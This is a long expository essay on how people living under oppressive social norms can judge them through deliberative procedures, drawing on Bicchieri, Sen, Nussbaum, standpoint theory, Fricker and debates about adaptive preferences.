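# How affected people can identify oppressive norms: participatory and deliberative procedures

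## Oppressive norms, and the difficulty of judging a norm that has shaped you

Participatory and deliberative procedures for identifying oppressive norms are organised discussions in which people who live under a social norm work out for themselves whether it harms them, and whether to drop, change or keep it. Educators, feminist groups, development workers and political theorists developed them, largely separately, from the 1960s onwards. The procedures respond to a problem with using people's own reports as evidence of harm. People grow up learning from their society's norms what to want and what to put up with, so those whom a norm harms may sincerely say that they have no complaint. Their answer therefore doesn't settle whether the norm is harmful, but ignoring it is hard to justify.

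### Social norms and oppressive norms

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies in a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule in that situation. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to follow it too, typically because those people think they ought to. Some people also need to believe that others may reward or punish them, with punishments ranging from gossip to ostracism.

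People want to comply with a social norm only while they hold certain expectations about others, which distinguishes social norms from habits, moral rules and laws. Tooth-brushing is a habit because people do it whatever they expect others to do. Someone may keep a moral rule even if everybody else abandons it. A law has formal penalties behind it.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how much people's choices under a norm depend on what they expect of each other. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about their own payoff defects whatever the other does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting on a cooperator, and cooperating alone last. Two such players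 will cooperate if each expects the other to cooperate, and defect if each expects the other to defect, so either pattern can last. Cooperation is a benign example, but Bicchieri notes that many norms do no social good and are still hard to get rid of once established.

A norm can persist even when most people no longer support it. Bicchieri imagines a community where most women dislike wearing the veil and do not think anyone ought to wear it. Each sees the others veiled, takes this for religious conviction, and concludes that they expect the same of her. They all comply, and each secretly thinks she is the deviant. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Because of it, an observer cannot infer approval from even complete conformity.

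Every social norm restricts somebody. A rule of equal shares stops whoever cuts a cake from taking a bigger slice, but the same person benefits from the rule when someone else cuts. An oppressive norm is one that systematically disadvantages members of a group and helps keep them in a subordinate position. For example, in *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes the customs at an Indian brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less money and had no chance of promotion. The low pay disadvantaged the women, and the bar on promotion kept them in the low-paid jobs.

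Arrangements like this can last partly because the people they disadvantage also depend on them. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) points out that members of a household cooperate to produce what they live on but are in conflict over how to divide it, and that customs about who does what and who gets what address both problems. Inequalities often survive, he writes, by "making allies out of the deprived", who come to accept the unequal order as legitimate. Sen argues that the notion of personal welfare applies even to people who don't think in those terms. Some scholars had concluded otherwise after observing that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. Sen replies that such perceptions vary within a society and shift with politics and paid work, and that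 a woman is undernourished whether or not she thinks of her own nourishment separately. By his count, the less developed countries had about 97 women for every 100 men, against 106 in Europe and North America, and he attributes part of such differences to unequal food and medical care.

### Three accounts of adaptive preference

The woman who privately dislikes her veil still knows what she wants, and a confidential interview might reveal it. Oppressive norms are harder to identify when they have changed what a person wants. An adaptive preference is, broadly, one that a person forms in response to restricted options, and it often helps keep her deprived. Authors disagree on the more detailed definition.

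The term comes from *Sour Grapes* (1983) by the social theorist Jon Elster, who based it on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster wanted to show a weakness in utilitarianism, which in the version he had in mind judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. In the title chapter, he observes that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was already sure he would not get them, yet a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping them from him, since he thinks they are sour anyway.

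Elster finds the preference suspect because of how it came about. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, sees nothing irrational in a Stoic or a Buddhist setting out to want only what the world offers. The fox, however, did not set out to change his wants. A blind causal mechanism fitted them to what he could get, without his noticing. Nussbaum reports that Elster distinguishes wants formed this way from those that come from learning, deliberate self-shaping or manipulation by somebody else. This leaves a rather narrow category, which does not obviously include a girl whose family taught her from infancy to expect little, because she never wanted more to begin with.

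Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, considers whether contentment or desire can measure how well a person is living. He imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen argues that it would be absurd to say this person is doing well because he is content. Strength of desire is no better as a measure, since people without hope stop desiring what they cannot have, and comparing desires therefore gives a distorted answer that favours the confident. A person can still value something she has given up wanting, and her lack of desire may show only "an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment". Sen gives more weight to what she would value on "serious and fearless reflection", which leaves a reason to ask her again under better conditions.

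Nussbaum recounts Sen's best-known evidence, a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers rated their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to be worse off than most in health and nutrition. It is unclear from the figures whether the widows felt well or had learnt not to complain to strangers. A government that planned its clinics from these answers would go wrong in either case, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone who intends to talk to the widows again.

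Nussbaum uses the lives of particular women as examples. Vasanti, an Indian woman, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She seems to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot once she left her own family for her husband's. She did not yet have the idea that he was violating her rights. Eventually she left, and when Nussbaum wrote she was helping other battered women take their cases to the police. Jayamma, who worked at the brick kiln, had adapted further. She saw nothing wrong with the unequal pay, or with her husband spending his earnings on himself while she supported the children. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women, without a reliable supply of clean water, who had not considered themselves malnourished until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. Unlike Vasanti, Jayamma and these women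 had to come to see their situation as bad before they could see it as one they had a right to escape.

Nussbaum sees nothing wrong in itself with people adapting their desires to their circumstances. Children stop wishing they could fly, and most short men give up on professional basketball, probably to their benefit. She objects when people stop wanting, or never learn to want, something that human beings have a right to. Identifying these cases requires an account of basic entitlements, which she gives as a list of central capabilities, the things a person should be able to do and be.

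The three accounts therefore pick out different people. The short man who talks himself out of basketball fits Elster's description but would not concern Sen or Nussbaum. Vasanti does not much resemble the fox, since she never stopped minding, and a satisfaction survey might well have registered her pain. Nussbaum counts her because she put up with something nobody should have to. The accounts also require different evidence. Elster's requires the history of a desire, which even the person who has it may not know. Sen's requires facts about food, illness and work that do not depend on what people report, and Nussbaum's requires a standard of entitlement. In *Adaptive preferences*, Terlazzo (2015) draws a related distinction between theories that philosophers develop to understand well-being for its own sake and political theories meant to help reduce oppression, and finds that the political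 ones are often less fully worked out. Nussbaum's account is the most directly useful of the three for judging norms, but it is also the most open to the question of who wrote the standard.

It is still unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. She also cites David Clark's review of evidence from development studies, which found only limited support for the idea. Nussbaum's cases show that adaptation happens, but they cover only a few lives, some told in hindsight, and can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

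### Who should judge

Both outsiders and insiders have difficulty judging a norm. Outsiders who pronounce on one may be imposing their own culture, and feminists who do so are regularly asked who they are to tell real women what is good for them. Outsiders also make mistakes of fact. Robeyns, following the philosopher Serene Khader, lists three: they mistake a woman's lack of options for a fact about her psychology, they overlook that she is giving up one good to protect another, or they fail to recognise a good life when it takes an unfamiliar form. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she has nowhere else to live may have no adaptive preference at all. Insiders are much less likely to miss that. But they judge the norm by values it helped to form, and Robeyns warns that a group that has grown up with low expectations may leave off its list of important things exactly those it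 has learnt to regard as out of reach.

There are three obvious candidates to judge whether a norm is oppressive. One is an expert with a list of what every person ought to have. Nussbaum calls the extreme version of this approach "platonism", in which what people actually want carries no weight. It takes injustice seriously even where nobody protests, but it disregards what people have learnt from living under the norm, including that the women in Andhra Pradesh liked the changes and would not have gone back. Nussbaum aims to avoid this defect by giving desire a limited part in justifying her own list.

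Alternatively, each individual's stated preference could decide. Nussbaum calls this "subjective welfarism". She grants that it comes from respect for persons, but objects that it leaves no way to criticise an unjust institution so long as its victims put up with it. If Jayamma accepts her wages, then on this view her wages are fine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Nussbaum cites, adds that the view is circular, because laws and institutions help to produce the preferences that are supposed to justify them. Some defenders have tried to repair the view by filtering the preferences first. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed to count only desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, a process that he called cognitive psychotherapy and believed to be free of values. Nussbaum replies that Brandt kept reaching conclusions that the facts alone could not support, for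 instance that it is irrational to care intensely about other people's attitudes.

The remaining candidate is the affected people reasoning together. They give reasons, listen to one another's, and may change their minds, whereas in a survey they would only report what they want. This plainly helps with pluralistic ignorance, because women who each believe they alone dislike a rule can find out otherwise by talking. It is less certain to help with adaptation, because people who share low expectations may also reinforce them in one another. Much probably depends on who is present. Nussbaum remarks that women in oppressive surroundings often say one thing in front of their oppressors and something very different to people they trust.

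This third answer has several sources. In north-east Brazil in the early 1960s, the educator Paulo Freire taught adults to read by having them discuss their own circumstances, and the critical awareness he hoped they would gain became known as conscientization. Robeyns sees the idea in a recent model of grassroots development by Solava Ibrahim, in which people reflect critically on their lives, form aspirations and plan how to act on them. In the late 1960s, women in the United States began meeting in consciousness-raising groups, where they compared their experiences and often discovered that they shared troubles each had thought were hers alone. Nussbaum traces many such methods to Marx's account of false consciousness, but notes that liberals such as Mill also held that injustice deforms desire. From the late 1980s, development workers adopted participatory rural appraisal, in which villagers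 themselves map, rank and diagnose their village's problems. Theorists of deliberative democracy argued that a collective decision gets its authority more from an exchange of reasons among equals than from a count of the preferences people started with.

Anyone who wants to put this answer into practice first has to decide whether the affected people are fit to judge, how much of the standard to fix beforehand, who takes part, and how to stop the locally powerful from taking over. They then have to run the sessions and need a way to reach a verdict even if participants disagree or decide that they like the norm. A programme in Senegalese villages went through all these steps. Afterwards, somebody has to find out whether views really changed and whether the verdict deserves trust. A few researchers have since begun collecting judgements of this kind for AI systems and turning them into rules,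 training data and tests.

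## Deciding whether affected people are fit to judge

Three arguments support letting affected people judge which norms are oppressive. The first is about what they know, the second is about the respect that others owe them as witnesses to their own lives, and the third is about what makes a norm legitimate. It helps to consider them separately, because they justify different amounts of authority and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

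### The argument from knowledge

People who live under a norm regularly experience effects that others don't notice, or would rather not notice. By comparing and analysing these experiences together, they can work out how the norm operates and how it has shaped their own opinion of it. So if the people best placed to understand a norm should judge it, the judges should be affected people who have analysed their experiences in this way.

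Philosophers have developed this argument as standpoint theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, feminist writers extended the Marxist idea of the proletariat's standpoint to women and other groups with little social and economic power. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock based her version on the sexual division of labour, arguing that the people who did most of the feeding, cleaning and child-rearing could see what men's accounts of society left out. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women who worked in white households and could observe those households closely without belonging to them. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, uses the term "inversion thesis" for the central idea that people often dismissed as uneducated or unreliable may know things that the privileged don't know, or have an interest in not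 knowing.

The philosopher of science Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, opposes the conventional view that beliefs tied to a social position are mere opinions until they are free of local interests and values. On that view, such ties can only be a source of bias. Wylie replies that whether an observer is neutral is a separate question from whether a claim is well supported. Someone with a stake in the matter may look for evidence that nobody else thought to collect, and others can then check it in the usual ways.

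Wylie reports that all sides of the debate over standpoint theory now reject the ideas that women share a fixed nature and that oppressed people automatically know better. Critics often attribute these ideas to standpoint theorists, but Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held them. Harding herself had criticised Hartsock for using psychoanalytic theory to explain how women come to think as they do. Harding pointed out that the traits Hartsock attributed to women closely matched those that other writers had attributed to Africans, men as well as women.

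Standpoint theorists avoid both ideas by distinguishing a social location from a standpoint. Everybody has a social location, a position in society that affects what they can see and have the concepts to describe. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, gives the example of overnight workers, who face much the same difficulties in Seattle as in Kansas City and know things about both cities from their job that day workers don't. They would have a standpoint only if they had also worked out together why they are the ones who work these shifts and how the arrangement has affected what they regard as normal. Philosophers call the claim that a standpoint requires this kind of effort the achievement thesis.

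The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright wants to drop the achievement thesis because somebody has to decide who has achieved a standpoint. He suspects that in practice, achieving one will mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". He proposes instead that a marginalised group's standpoint on a question is whatever would win a majority vote among its affected members. Milanovich replies that such a vote would accurately represent the group's beliefs but would not examine how social arrangements produced them. That reply seems right about adaptive preferences, since a vote at Jayamma's brick kiln might well have endorsed the women's wages. But Bright has identified a danger for any procedure that relies on reflection. If the organisers count a group as having reflected only once it condemns the norm, they have settled the verdict in advance. To avoid this, they would have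 to assess what the group did, such as whether it heard from members who disagreed, separately from what it concluded.

The philosopher Lidal Dror questions whether oppression gives people an advantage in knowledge. His main reason, quoted in Vanello's *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025), is that the wrongness of oppression consists largely in "objective features about the ways in which people are treated", such as unequal treatment and restricted freedom. Anybody can in principle establish these. At the brick kiln, an outsider could have shown that women did heavier work for less money by reading the wage book and watching for a day who carried what. Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, because they tend to have more relevant experience and more reason to want to understand it. But outsiders can make up most of the difference if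 they take the trouble, which is why Dror blames them for their ignorance.

Vanello agrees with much of this but thinks it misses something. A person who has suffered a serious wrong has to make sense of her life as the life of someone to whom this happened, which is itself painful. Only she can report on that from experience, and since the pain is part of what makes the act wrong, her report is evidence about the wrong as well as about her feelings. Vanello gives the example of the Holocaust. A historian may know far more about its causes than a survivor does, yet we would not regard the historian's lecture as a replacement for the survivor's testimony. Vanello does not claim that survivors are better placed overall.

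A weaker version of the argument from knowledge therefore still holds. Affected people usually have relevant evidence, and when a norm humiliates or frightens them, only they can provide some of it, which is a good reason to go to them first. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* takes roughly this position ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry). It argues that social location is an imperfect guide to who knows more, so investigators can use it to decide where to look for evidence, but are not obliged on grounds of knowledge alone to defer to what they hear. Affected people's advantage in knowledge is probably smallest where they have adapted most to a norm, since a woman who has stopped minding a norm has less reason to find out how it works.

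### The argument from respect

A second argument applies even if affected people know no more than anyone else. We normally give people the benefit of the doubt when they talk about their own lives, and belonging to an oppressed group is not by itself evidence of bad judgement. Discounting a person's testimony only because she belongs to such a group therefore wrongs her, and the burden of proof should fall on the doubter.

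Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves, out of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Talk of adaptive preferences can encourage this. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, discusses the finding that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. Many also turn down cures and oppose prenatal screening for their conditions. Non-disabled people who are sure that disability is a tragedy can explain all this away by saying that disabled people have adapted to it. Begon warns that dismissing a group that already struggles to get a hearing may be a serious injustice, and may then be used to excuse interfering in its members' lives.

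Feminists have made the same mistake about women in other countries. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two imaginary women who recur in these discussions. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows patriarchal practices only because others force her to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" follows them because she fully accepts the norms behind them. Narayan thinks most real women are neither. She discusses a community of secluded Muslim women in Delhi who found veiling uncomfortable and knew that seclusion limited their education and movement, but who also valued the respectability and standing it gave them. Narayan describes such women as bargaining with patriarchy. They accept some things they don't want in order to get others they do, because nobody offers them the two separately. Someone who noted only their approval of the veil, or only their complaints about it, would have misunderstood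 them.

Fricker's other category, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her own experience. Vanello recounts part of Fricker's main example, the case of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University whom an eminent academic repeatedly molested at work. Wood left her job and applied for unemployment benefit, but she could not find words for what had happened and gave her reasons as personal. The office turned her down. She later met with other women, who all had similar stories, and together they settled on the name "sexual harassment". Fricker had argued in an earlier article, *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege*, that the powerful have an unfair advantage in structuring how everyone understands the social world, and Wood's case is one consequence of that advantage. The case also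 supports group discussion in particular, because an interviewer would still have recorded only "personal reasons" even after believing everything Wood said.

People who hear testimony of oppression face a related temptation to believe only what makes sense to them. The philosopher Katharina Anna Sodoma argues that they should try to understand the testimony by empathising with the speaker, but should not make their acceptance of it depend on whether they succeed.

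However, we can respect a person without treating her contentment as proof that she has what she is entitled to. Begon distinguishes two kinds of unreliable preference. A well-being adaptive preference is a poor guide to what is good for the person who holds it, because it rests on influences she is unaware of and would reject if she knew about them. A justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what others owe her, though it may be rational. For instance, a disabled student may decide not to apply to a university that treats disabled people badly. Her decision may be the best one available, but it doesn't show that the university has treated her fairly.

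Begon's earlier paper, *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), applies the distinction to the widows in Sen's survey from Bengal. A malnourished widow who gives her food to her children might care more about their health than her own, or might be counting on them to look after her later. Neither motive would make her irrational or justify giving widowers priority at the clinic. A government can therefore decline to base its health policy on her contentment without insulting her. Respect entitles affected people to a serious hearing and to a reason from anyone who disagrees with them, but it doesn't make them right about what justice requires.

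### The argument from legitimacy

People enforce norms through gossip, exclusion or worse. According to the argument from legitimacy, a norm therefore needs a justification that the people subject to it could accept in a fair discussion, where nobody is under threat and everybody has the relevant information and a chance to speak. Without one, some people are simply imposing the norm on others. It is hard to establish whether such a justification exists without asking the people concerned under something like those conditions, so they should hold the discussion themselves. In the best-known version of the principle, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse.

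This argument would still apply if an expert already knew the right answer, because the expert's knowing it would not mean that the women accepted it. It also involves more people than the other two arguments. A rule that wives must obey their husbands places demands on husbands as well, so they too would have to find it acceptable. The argument from legitimacy therefore does not by itself explain why the people a norm harms should have more say than those who gain from it. To explain that, one has to add that those who gain can usually make themselves heard already, or that they would not accept the norm if they were the ones it harmed.

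The word "could" matters because people's actual acceptance of a norm does little to justify it. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* quotes the remark that women's compliance with sexist norms "does not legitimate those norms". Only acceptance under fair conditions counts, but Nussbaum raises a difficulty. She considers educational videos that the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian organisation, made to give women a better idea of their options. If the videos had instead taught women to hide at home all day, or that they were made for physical abuse, nobody would have called the result progress. Nussbaum concludes that we approve of such procedures because we already hold that self-respect and economic independence are good. Defenders of fair discussion can answer that a video telling women they were made for abuse would itself violate the conditions of fairness. But then those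 conditions are not neutral, since they include the idea that the women are equals whose agreement matters.

### The circularity objection

One objection is that people who live under an oppressive norm can't judge it reliably, because the norm has distorted the values they would use to judge it. They also can't reliably judge whether discussion has corrected those values, because they have to use the same values to do it. If a group of women discusses a norm and concludes that it is fair, they may still be under its influence. If they conclude that it is unfair, discussion may have freed them from that influence, or they may have adopted the views of whoever ran the sessions, and they can't tell which.

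The objection is strongest against the argument from knowledge, which requires that reflection improve people's understanding. It also threatens the argument from legitimacy, since agreement means little if the norm has trained people to agree. It is weaker against the argument from respect, because a person can deserve a hearing even when she is mistaken.

Having outsiders judge instead doesn't avoid the problem, because they also grew up under norms, some of them oppressive. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* describes an apparent vicious circle in Nussbaum's method for drawing up her list of central capabilities. The list is supposed to come out of discussion among people with reliable preferences, but a person's preferences count as reliable only if she values what is on the list. This doesn't show that affected people judge well, only that nobody can certify their own judgement from scratch.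 The useful question is therefore whether a group can improve its judgement from where it starts, and there are four main reasons to think that it can.

Usually only part of a person's outlook is distorted. Vasanti, for instance, never stopped minding her husband's violence. The undistorted part can be enough to expose the distorted part. Begon gives the example of a woman who gave up her hope of becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher had subtly undermined her. If she finds this out, she has grounds to reconsider, because she doesn't believe that women are unsuited to science. But learning where a preference came from doesn't always lead someone to reconsider it. Begon also imagines a disabled person who learns in therapy that one of their preferences comes from stigma, but pushes the thought to the back of their mind and goes on insisting that they never wanted to go to university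 anyway.

Begon also identifies a more serious limit. A person may have absorbed a whole set of oppressive norms that fit together. A woman who accepts her lack of political rights may also hold general views about women's abilities and their place in the home from which that acceptance follows. If she examines her reasons, she will find that she agrees with them. Begon thinks this can happen after sustained oppression, at least regarding particular opportunities, though some would call it psychologically implausible because the woman must often have seen herself and other women act competently. Barnes suggests looking for signs of discord in the rest of a person's life, such as anxiety and fear. But ordinary sexism may produce no such signs, as Begon points out, and people are often anxious about things they really want.

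A norm does not affect every member of a group in the same way. One woman may have lived in a town where people did things differently, and another may have seen the norm ruin her sister. Discussion lets each of them learn from what the others still see clearly. How much this helps depends partly on how reliable each member's judgment is, as Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows. Suppose that eleven people each judge a norm independently and vote. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If the norm has reduced each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than one person judging alone. People in a discussion also influence each other, so their judgments are not independent. This can help if they exchange evidence but hurts if they only repeat a common assumption.

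Survey figures suggest that opinion can be very uniform. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) cites a report on the World Values Survey in which 96% of women in Rwanda said that wife-beating could be justified. If we drew groups of eleven women at random from such a population, nearly two-thirds of the groups would include no one who disagreed. However, Baber doubts that all these answers express moral views. When a survey asks whether a husband "is justified" in hitting his wife in various situations, a woman who has never come across another code of conduct may think it is asking what the local code allows. There may therefore be more disagreement than the figures suggest.

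Criticism can also start from values that people already hold. A widow who eats last for her children's sake can consider what will happen to them if she falls ill, without needing a theory of women's rights. Since she supplies the standard herself, nobody can object that it was imposed from outside. But this kind of criticism can only go as far as her values allow. The woman whose sexist beliefs all fit together might conclude that she should eat a little more to serve her family better, and not question the rest of the arrangement. Whoever runs the discussion also influences the outcome by choosing which of her values to start from.

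Finally, organisers can change people's options before asking for their views. If a village gets a safe place for women to go, or an employer opens better-paid jobs to them, the women's choices are then evidence that doesn't depend on how well they can examine their own views. This is the most direct answer to the circularity objection, because the evidence comes from outside the discussion. But it is often expensive, and organisers can't always suspend a norm for a trial. A refusal is also hard to interpret, since a woman who turns down a new job may not want it, may not trust the offer to last, or may still believe that such work is not for people like her.

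These replies make it reasonable to give a group's conclusions more weight when its members came to the discussion with different experiences, gave reasons they can trace to their own values, and had real alternatives. They don't let the group certify that it has overcome a norm's influence. It remains a problem if every member has fully internalised the norm, and more discussion among the same people may not solve it.

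### Sensible choices among bad options

Baber thinks such cases are rare, which would make the problem smaller. In her view, most women whom philosophers describe as having adaptive preferences are making sensible choices among bad options. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, so a person can prefer something without longing for it. A dieter who has stopped craving cheese still prefers it to vegetables if she would eat it once it stopped being fattening. Likewise, a woman can prefer a better life without wishing for it.

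Baber rereads Nussbaum's cases in this way. Vasanti, she suggests, ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and homelessness without beatings last. She stayed because she believed that only the last two were available. She had good grounds for that belief, but it was false. Contrary to custom, her family would take her back, and she left once she knew this. Jayamma saw how other women like her fared, concluded that she had no chance of a better job, and saved herself the frustration of wanting one. Baber thinks that she would have eagerly accepted one if offered. The women in Andhra Pradesh learnt from the government's programme that they could get clean water and a health visitor, and so began to demand them.

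For contrast, Baber describes a case in which she thinks preferences did change. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, several employees held in the vault grew attached to their captors. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that in such a situation your values and morals change in some way. The hostages resisted a chance to be rescued, whereas Vasanti and the women in Andhra Pradesh took opportunities when they came.

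Baber's reading of Vasanti is convincing and fits Nussbaum's own report. Her reading of Jayamma is more speculative, because nobody offered Jayamma a better job. Baber complains that Nussbaum never asked the women what they thought their rights were, but Baber didn't ask them either, and both philosophers are interpreting the same few stories. Baber's argument also depends partly on how she defines a preference. If a preference is whatever someone would choose with full information, then almost any change of mind that follows new information counts as discovering an old preference. That description is more natural when a woman learns that her family will take her back than when she learns that other people live by a different moral code. Baber reports that the share of women who thought it all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013 in Nigeria, and from 39%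 to 10% over a similar period in Benin. She suggests that education and contact with other ways of life showed women that local custom might be wrong, but one could equally say that their values changed.

In practice, what organisers ask about first matters more than what we call this change. If Baber is right about even a large minority of cases, organisers who start with values will misread those cases. Asked whether a wife should stay with a violent husband, a woman with nowhere to go may say yes, and the organisers may then spend months trying to raise her consciousness when she needed somewhere to live. They should first find out what she thinks would happen if she left, who would take her in, and how she would eat. They should then check whether she is right, since she may be mistaken, as Vasanti was. After that they can ask what she would do if she had a home and an income of her own.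 Hypothetical questions like this are useful because, as with Begon's disabled student, whether she would apply to an accessible university reveals much more about what she wants than her decision not to apply. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) similarly recommends examining the norms and material conditions that determine which options seem viable to patients, rather than evaluating their preferences in isolation.

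Asking about options first also weakens the circularity objection. A woman doesn't need undistorted values to report that her brothers would turn her away, and other people can check whether this is true. If she says she would leave tomorrow if she had a house, she has no adapted preference to correct, and the norm is harming her by her own account. The same is true of Narayan's women in Delhi if they would give up seclusion as soon as they could do so and stay respectable. Organisers still need to ask about values when people say they would change nothing even with better options. Baber accepts that there may be such women, who know about other ways of life and still prefer a code that subordinates them. When someone gives this answer, the organisers should ask for her reasons and whether she believes the better options would really be open to her.

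## Deciding how much of the answer is fixed in advance

Suppose organisers ask a woman about her options, and she says she would change nothing even if she had better ones. They still have to decide what her answer shows about the norm. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, discusses an example of Sen's in which a society bans female education and a woman there says that education has no value. She may have talked herself out of wanting something she couldn't have, she may have decided that objecting wasn't worth the consequences, or she may mean what she says.

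Organisers could accept whatever verdict a fair discussion reaches. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib and Amartya Sen defend versions of this design. Organisers could instead start from a list of things everyone has a right to, as Nussbaum does, and use discussion to work out how to provide them. Khader proposes something in between. Organisers use a rough idea of a decent life to decide which preferences to look into, then reach a conclusion by deliberating with the person concerned.

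### Leaving the verdict to a fair discussion

Benhabib builds on Habermas's principle that a valid norm is one that everyone affected could agree to. Her 1996 essay *Toward a Deliberative Model of Democratic Legitimacy* gives all participants the same chance to speak, to question each other and to open a debate. They may also challenge the choice of topic, the rules of the discussion and how those rules are applied. Organisers who followed her would leave open at the start whether the education ban is wrong, but they would have to make sure that the woman could speak safely and put the ban on the agenda. In practice these conditions already count against the ban, because people who have never been to school rarely debate on equal terms with people who have.

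Sen is concerned with capabilities, meaning a person's real opportunities to do or be something. A man who fasts and a man who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to eat. Sen accepts lists of capabilities but objects to a single fixed list "chosen by a theorist without any general social discussion or public reasoning".

Jansson finds two processes in what Sen calls public reasoning. One works through democratic institutions such as elections and a free press. In the other, people examine their own values in conversation with people who live differently. Sen thinks a society needs both, because a vote conveys little about why people voted as they did, and because good institutions don't automatically stop people from oppressing one another. He compares a person's limited experience to the view of the sky from earth, where the sun and the moon look about the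 same size. Someone who didn't know how far away they were might conclude that they were the same size. Likewise, a woman who has only ever met uneducated women may misjudge what education could do for her, and women who went to school can give her some of the information she lacks. Sen expects such conversations to make people less partial, but not completely impartial. In his sense, a person has "reason to value" something if she still endorses it after this kind of scrutiny and has some reason for doing so.

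If the woman in Sen's example went through all this and still saw no value in education, Sen would apparently have to accept her answer for her own life. Critics worry that a group could reach a terrible conclusion through the same process, or that a majority could outvote the people the norm harms. Nussbaum considers a purely procedural approach too empty to be much use in pursuing justice.

Jansson makes the opposite complaint, that Sen's procedure already has values built into it. Sen values deliberation before anyone has deliberated about whether to do so. As she reads him, deliberation is meant to help people direct their own lives, so he has already decided that people have reason to value autonomy and the abilities it requires. This makes him a perfectionist, someone who holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Other people might prefer to take their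 values from their religion, their grandmother or the head of their tribe without justifying them by critical reflection, but Sen's procedure excludes this from the start.

Sen could answer that his idea of autonomy doesn't require a person to want anything in particular. On a purely formal view, a smoker is autonomous if he reflects on his smoking and wants to want to smoke. Jansson rejects this answer for two reasons. First, even formal autonomy is an ideal that Sen adopts before any discussion. Second, someone who has adapted thoroughly to a terrible situation could pass the formal test, like the prisoner in Monty Python's *Life of Brian* who hangs in chains and praises the Romans for it. Because Sen worries about adaptive preferences, he needs to say something about the circumstances in which people form their values, and that commits him to a fuller view of what is good for them.

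Jansson is probably right about this, but she suggests that Sen could accept the charge and keep the theory. Organisers can also accept it and go ahead, if they are open about it. A meeting in which everyone has to give reasons favours people who already think that customs need them, and puts a participant who answers "because my mother did it" at a disadvantage. The organisers can at least explain why they are asking for reasons, accept her answer, and let others question it but not laugh at it.

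### Fixing a list of entitlements

Nussbaum would settle the case of the education ban much faster, because her list of ten central capabilities includes literacy, political liberties and bodily integrity. On her view, the ban is unjust whatever the woman says about it. Nussbaum argues that any standard with content has to rank some of the things people want above others, and that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. Her list includes many things that people throughout history have preferred not to grant to women, and if she removed every item that somebody objected to, it would be useless for criticising anything.

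*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) quotes a passage that shows how strictly Nussbaum applies this. If someone habitually doesn't want an item on the list, her preference "will not count in the social choice function", the rule for turning individual preferences into a collective decision. An equally habitual desire for the same item does count because it agrees with the list, even though both preferences may have formed in the same way.

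People still have things to discuss under this design, because Nussbaum states her entitlements in general terms. Each society has to work out, for instance, what an adequate education means there. She also requires governments to provide opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. The government in Sen's example would have to open its schools to women, but the woman could stay at home.

It can be hard to tell whether someone is declining an opportunity or never really had it. Nussbaum distinguishes three stages of capability, using reading as an example. Nearly every child is born with a basic capability to learn to read. She has an internal capability once she has learnt, and a combined capability if she also has books. Terlazzo thinks other items on Nussbaum's list are less straightforward. A man raised to think only of his own interests may have people around him to care for, but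 in a meaningful sense he can't care for them, because he sees no value in it. If being able to do something sometimes requires valuing it, then in those cases a person can't freely turn it down until she values it, and her refusal would be evidence that she still lacks the capability.

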